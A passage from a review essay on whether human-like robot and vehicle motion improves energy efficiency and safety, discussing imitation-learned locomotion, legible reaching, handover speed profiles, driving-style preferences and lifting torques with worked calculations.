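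The recordings brought the knee's share of the work close to the human range and doubled the ankle's share, but moved the hip's share further from the human range. Part of the gap at the ankle exists because the human figures include energy that tendons return. The robot copied how people's joints move, but its motors did not divide the work as people's joints do.

The usual measure of robot energy, which is based on torque and speed, leaves out the energy an electric motor uses to hold a joint still. The motor does no mechanical work, but it heats up, and the heat grows with the square of the torque. When a 33-kilogram robot stands on one leg with the knee 5 centimetres in front of the line of its weight, the knee motor has to hold about 16 newton-metres. At 10 centimetres it has to hold 33, which produces four times as much heat, but the measure is zero in both cases. *ECO*, *GaitSpan*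 and Choi and colleagues all use this measure. Straighter knees may therefore save more battery power than the published figures suggest, but those figures aren't enough to work out how much.

One remedy is to keep the imitation and add a reward calculated from the robot's own masses. Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards*, tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that learned from 4.5 seconds of recorded dog movement. Their reward uses a measure of how well the robot's posture softens the shock when a foot hits the ground. For movement in a single direction, it is

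impact mitigation = 1 − (shock with free joints / shock with locked joints)

If locked joints would produce a shock of 8 units and free joints produce 2, the free joints remove 0.75 of the shock. The reward is the negative natural logarithm of the share that remains, so it rises from 1.39 when 0.75 is removed to 2.30 when 0.90 is removed. The table gives the cost of transport on flat ground.

| Speed (metres per second) | Dog recordings | Dog recordings and impact reward | Hand-written rewards | Hand-written rewards and impact reward |
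|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 2.0 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The impact reward lowered the cost of transport in all 12 comparisons, including those on rough ground. Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that it improved energy efficiency by up to 32%, but the reductions they list average 11%, and the largest is about 20%. They have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

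In the same simulations, before either robot received the impact reward, the one that copied a dog used 28–51% more energy on flat ground than the one with hand-written rewards. Other factors besides imitation contributed to this difference. The hand-written rewards included small penalties for torque and acceleration, and the robot trained with them could also sense how fast its body was moving, which the imitator could not. The robot's build also made a dog a poor model. It can fly as well as walk, so it carries a motor and a propeller at each knee, where the extra mass takes a lot of energy to swing.

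## Human-like movement and safety around people

Safety around a robot can mean that people can predict what it will do, that it avoids harmful contact and falls, or that people feel safe beside it. Roboticists often expect human-like movement to make robots safer. *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018), for example, states that people feel safer the more a robot's movements resemble a human's. But evidence for one kind of safety doesn't establish the others. A robot can roll predictably into someone's leg, and passengers may feel safe in a car that follows the one ahead too closely.

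### Reaching for one of two cups

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they know the goal, and legible if observers who do not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Suppose two cups stand close together and a robot reaches for the one on the right. A straight reach is the most predictable, but for much of the way it could also be a reach for the left cup. If the robot first swings out to the right, its goal becomes clear sooner, although few people would expect the detour.

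Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, put this into formulas. They assume that observers expect the robot to keep some cost low, and that a path seems exponentially less likely the more it costs. If the cost is the length of the path and both cups are equally likely at the start, an observer's confidence in the right cup is

P(right cup) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − L)/k))

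Here R and L are how much closer the hand has come to the right and left cups, and k sets how much extra length observers tolerate. Suppose the cups stand 40 centimetres in front of the hand, 10 centimetres to either side of the middle, and k is 5 centimetres. The swinging reach in the table heads for a point 20 centimetres forward and 12 to the right, then turns toward the cup.

| Distance the hand has moved forward | Confidence, straight reach | Confidence, swinging reach |
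|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 58% | 68% |
| 20 centimetres | 71% | 87% |

The detour adds 2.2 centimetres to the path but lowers the predictability score, exp(−length/k), by about a third. People who rate clips of finished movements see which cup the robot takes, so they can compare its path with the one they would expect for that cup. They would probably rate the straight reach higher. But the detour would be better for somebody at the table who wants the other cup.

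To test the distinction, Dragan and Srinivasa's team recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of straight and exaggerated reaches by a moving dot, a human arm, or a two-armed robot called HERB. Some participants knew the goal, imagined the reach, and rated how well the video matched it on a seven-point scale. On average, they rated the straight reach 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which were higher for earlier correct answers, averaged 6.75 for the exaggerated reach and 5.73 for the straight one.

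Both effects were small, and HERB's straight reach matched expectations no better than its exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach, each imagined a different path. One expected it to move one joint at a time, so people don't always expect a robot to move like a person.

Larger detours made the dot's goal clearer only up to a point. Halfway through the largest detour, viewers were less sure of the goal and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object. In one simulated example, exaggerating the path to make the goal clearer also moved it closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect.

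Legible movement helps people work with a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues report that teamwork was more fluent with legible motion than with predictable motion, and that coordination was poorer when the robot's planner ignored the observer. But *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reports that when people shared a task with the robot HERB, legible motion cut the time they needed to infer its goal by 33% without making them feel safer.

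*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that a robot with a clear goal can still surprise people by trembling or abruptly changing its plan. It recommends that the robot yield or ask when its movement cannot resolve an ambiguity. A robot can also announce its plans with lights, text or sound, none of which requires it to move like a person. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares these signals with body motion.

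### Handing over an object

In a handover, the receiver has to predict where and when the object will arrive. In *Human-Robot Interaction in Handing-Over Tasks*, Huber, Rickert and colleagues tested 12 people taking wooden cubes from a two-armed robot with an animated head. In one condition, the robot's gripper followed a minimum-jerk path, a straight line with the bell-shaped speed profile of a human reach. In the other, each joint followed a trapezoidal profile, common in industry, in which it sped up steadily, turned at a constant speed and slowed down steadily, and the gripper moved along a curve. In *Human Preferences in Industrial Human-Robot Interactions*, Huber, Lenz and colleagues repeated the comparison with an industrial arm.

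| Robot and profile | Receiver's reaction time (seconds) | Gripper's peak speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid set-up, minimum jerk | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Humanoid set-up, trapezoidal | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| Industrial arm, minimum jerk | 0.69 | 1.67 |
| Industrial arm, trapezoidal | 0.86 | 1.74 |

The speeds for the humanoid set-up are averages of each movement's peak, while those for the industrial arm are the highest reached. With both robots, people reacted sooner to the minimum-jerk profile. However, reaction time here means the interval between the robot's peak speed and the receiver's. If the trapezoidal movement peaked earlier, the interval would be longer even if receivers moved at the same moment. The comparison for the humanoid set-up also includes only eight people, because the researchers excluded four.

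The ratings are little evidence that resemblance to human movement made people feel safe. With the humanoid set-up, people felt safer under the minimum-jerk profile but did not rate it as more human-like. The trapezoidal profile was about 50% faster at its peak and made the arm oscillate, and either could have worried them. With the industrial arm, whose two profiles had nearly the same peak speed, people rated both about equally human-like and equally safe.

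In other experiments, people liked human-like motion profiles. *An Experimental Validation and Comparison of Reaching Motion Models for Unconstrained Handovers* (2021) describes an early one in which a robot seemed more careful, pleasant and skilled when its speed profile resembled minimum jerk than when it moved like a typical industrial robot. *IOC based trajectory generation to increase human acceptance of robot motions* (Hoogerwerf, Bharatheesha and Clever, 2021) reports a small test of a robot that minimized a cost function inferred from human reaches. People found its movements more human-like than standard ones and felt at least as comfortable and safe.

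When a robot is slow, the exact path may not matter. Calvert, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories*, used a robot arm to hand objects to 32 people along four paths, all based on models of human reaching. Ratings of the four paths did not differ significantly on any of ten questions, including those about safety and naturalness. People felt very safe (about 6.5 on a seven-point scale) with movement they found only moderately human-like (about 4.5). The robot took four seconds to make a movement that takes people about 1.2 seconds. On average, the receivers began to reach 4.15 to 4.28 seconds after the robot started, which suggests that most waited until it had stopped and had no need to predict its path.

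*Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (Keenan and Dessing, 2025) gives a better idea of which part of a human-like movement helps. In virtual reality, participants used a hand-held tool to take a peg from a robot arm. The arm moved with minimum jerk, at constant speed, with constant acceleration, or in two bursts. With minimum jerk or two bursts, participants brought the tool closer to the peg on the first approach and needed less adjustment afterwards.

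People do not normally reach in two bursts, so a general resemblance to human movement cannot explain the benefit. Both helpful profiles slow down before the end, whereas an arm with constant acceleration arrives at twice its average speed. In another experiment by Keenan and Dessing, participants took longer to reach the peg when the robot turned it to its final angle only in the second half of the movement. Turning the peg earlier helps the receiver, whether or not a person would turn it early.

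Training a robot on human movement does not guarantee that it reproduces the timing that partners rely on. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid on 99 pointing movements that a person had demonstrated by guiding its arm by hand. Fitts's law, which relates a movement's duration to its difficulty, accounted for 74% of the variation in duration in these demonstrations and 60% in simulation. The pattern did not hold on the real robot. Its arm often reached the two-centimetre target but circled it instead of stopping, so a partner would have had trouble telling when it had finished.

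That test used one robot and one operator, and the controller did not use the robot's sensors during each movement, so other humanoids may do better. Liu and colleagues argue that designers should aim to make humanoids compatible with people rather than similar to them.

### Contact in the middle of a movement and at the end

How badly a moving arm hurts someone depends partly on its energy at the moment of contact:

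energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Suppose two identical arms cover the same straight line in the same time. One follows a human-like minimum-jerk profile, and the other speeds up for a third of the time, moves steadily for a third and slows down for a third. The minimum-jerk arm peaks at 1.875 times its average speed and the other at 1.5 times, so the minimum-jerk arm has 56% more kinetic energy at its peak. After nine-tenths of the time, however, it has slowed to 0.24 times its average speed, compared with 0.45 for the other, and has less than a third as much kinetic energy. The human-like movement is therefore gentler on a person waiting at the end but rougher on someone who leans into the middle.

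Engineers can also prevent contact without making a robot look human. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* describes a robotic arm that adjusts its safety margin based on the uncertainty in its predictions of where a person's hand will go. This reduced violations of the safety zone about tenfold. The researchers did not measure whether people felt safer.

Falls are also hard to judge by eye. In the downhill-walking experiments, cautious-looking steps did not reliably go with greater stability.

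### The driving style people believe is theirs

Studies of automated driving can test directly whether people want a machine to behave as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), 15 students drove in a simulator. On a later day, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove itself in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. They did not know that one of the styles was their own. The researchers scored how defensive each style was using measurements such as following distance, braking distance and speed in turns.

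On average, the participants preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. Depending on the task, 80–93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46–67% failed to identify their own. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own correlated more strongly with that of their preferred style (0.86) than with that of their actual style (0.40).

A car trained on recordings of these drivers would therefore often drive more aggressively than they wanted. Training it on their answers to "does this drive like you?" would probably bring it closer to their wishes, because they described how they would like to drive rather than how they do. Judgments of resemblance may thus reflect less risk-taking than recordings do.

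The difference between actual and preferred style was significant in only two of the four tasks. In another task, several participants had kept more distance than even the defensive car, and some disliked that distance when they saw it. One participant, watching a replay of their own driving, thought the car left more room than they would have. Basu and colleagues measured distances and speeds, not crashes, so a more defensive score is only indirect evidence of lower risk.

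The right distance depends on the machine. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap of at least

gap = speed × delay before braking

At 25 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to start braking travels 37.5 metres in that time, while an automated car that takes 0.3 seconds travels 7.5 metres. A 20-metre gap would be too short for the driver but long enough for the car. If fog delayed the car's sensors by two seconds, the car would need more than 50 metres, and copying an ordinary driver's gap could cause a crash.

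People may keep driving in a risky way because they seldom suffer for it. Suppose that following too closely causes a crash on one trip in 10,000. A driver who makes 500 trips a year has a 61% chance of going ten years without one, and may conclude that the gap is safe. Recordings of that driver would show the short gap but probably no crash. If a fleet of cars copied the habit on a million trips, about 100 of them would end in a crash. Even frequent penalties may not correct such habits; the button-pressers' safety margins stayed too small despite days of practice.

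### Lifting a heavy box

Damage from lifting can build up slowly, so people would also find it hard to learn the safest technique from experience. *Minimal Observations Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Predicting Human Box-Lifting Motions* (2025) fitted ten costs, with weights that changed over time, to the movements of people lifting heavy boxes. According to the fitted weights, people first keep the torques in their legs low, then make the movement smooth, and finally avoid hitting the table. The predictions were off by an average of 11.5 degrees per joint. As in the reaching studies, weights that change over time are weak evidence of what people are trying to do.

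If people do start by sparing their legs, they may not be sparing their backs. For someone holding still, the torque that the back muscles must balance is roughly

torque = 9.8 × (upper-body mass × its distance + box mass × its distance)

with both distances measured forward from the lower spine. Suppose that the upper body weighs 35 kilograms and the box 15. A person who stoops, with the upper body's centre 20 centimetres forward and the box 40, has to balance 127 newton-metres. Squatting with a more upright back might bring the upper body's centre to 15 centimetres and reduce the torque to 110. But if the bent knees push the box 10 centimetres further out, the torque rises to 125, and nearly all of the advantage is gone. An observer who looks only for bent knees and a straight back would miss this.

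A robot that helps someone lift a box needs to predict that person's usual movement so that it doesn't pull against them. But it doesn't have to encourage that movement, and could hold the box closer to the person's body than they would. A humanoid that lifts alone has no spinal discs to protect, but its waist motor has to supply a similar torque, so its best posture depends on how strong that motor is compared with its leg motors.

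### Whether people feel safe when they are safe

If comfort ratings followed measured risk, engineers could use them to find dangerous movements. The handover results offer some evidence of such a link, because people felt less safe with the faster, oscillating movement of the humanoid set-up. But the industrial arm moved faster still, and people rated their feeling of safety above 4 out of 5 with both profiles. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the ratings do not show how people would respond if only the speed changed.

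Feelings of safety also depend on what people believe about a machine. The University of Michigan School of Information reports that riders rated an automated car's safety 8.9–13.8% higher if they believed it had certain personality traits, such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. A friendly voice could encourage that belief without making the car safer. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a review that found human-like appearance does not consistently make people's trust match a system's reliability.

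Measuring people's behaviour can supplement their ratings. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026), a study of robots in hallways, uses both people's answers about whether the robot will bump into them and records of their unnecessary turns and changes of speed. Someone who reports feeling safe but keeps swerving may be less comfortable than the rating suggests. But both measure reactions to the robot, and a person can feel calm while in danger. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human--Robot Interaction* (2026) therefore treats physical safety, efficient work and social acceptability as separate aims.

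Some risks are invisible until something goes wrong. Suppose two robots approach a person along the same path at 1 m/s. One can brake immediately at 5 m/s², so it stops within 10 centimetres. The other takes half a second to react and brakes a fifth as hard, so it needs a metre. As long as nobody steps in front of them, clips of the two robots look identical, and no rater could tell which is safer. Engineers have to make both robots stop and measure the distance to find the difference.

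### When people can rely on the resemblance

Human-like movement makes a machine safer when it helps people nearby predict correctly what the machine will do next. It matters less for people who already know the machine. Huber, Kupferberg and colleagues (2013), in *Spatiotemporal Movement Planning and Rapid Adaptation for Manual Interaction*, found that they could explain the timing of handovers by assuming that receivers combine what they see with expectations they update after each trial. A factory worker who takes parts from the same robot arm every day can therefore learn to predict its movements even if they are not human-like. But Dragan and Srinivasa report that familiarity helped people predict a robot's direct movements and helped much less with more unnatural ones. A hospital visitor who meets a robot once in a corridor has no time to learn how it moves and must rely on experience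 with people.

The same visitor may also step in front of a robot with a brisk human walk, assuming it can stop as a person would. If the robot needs a metre to stop, its human-like walk has made the encounter more dangerous. A walk that showed the robot's limits would be safer, even if raters found it less natural.

Designers can copy the parts of human movement that help others anticipate what comes next, such as slowing down before a handover, and set speeds and distances from tests of the machine. An automated car can brake early at a crossing, as a considerate driver would, so pedestrians can tell it will stop. It should still calculate its following distance from the performance of its own sensors and brakes.
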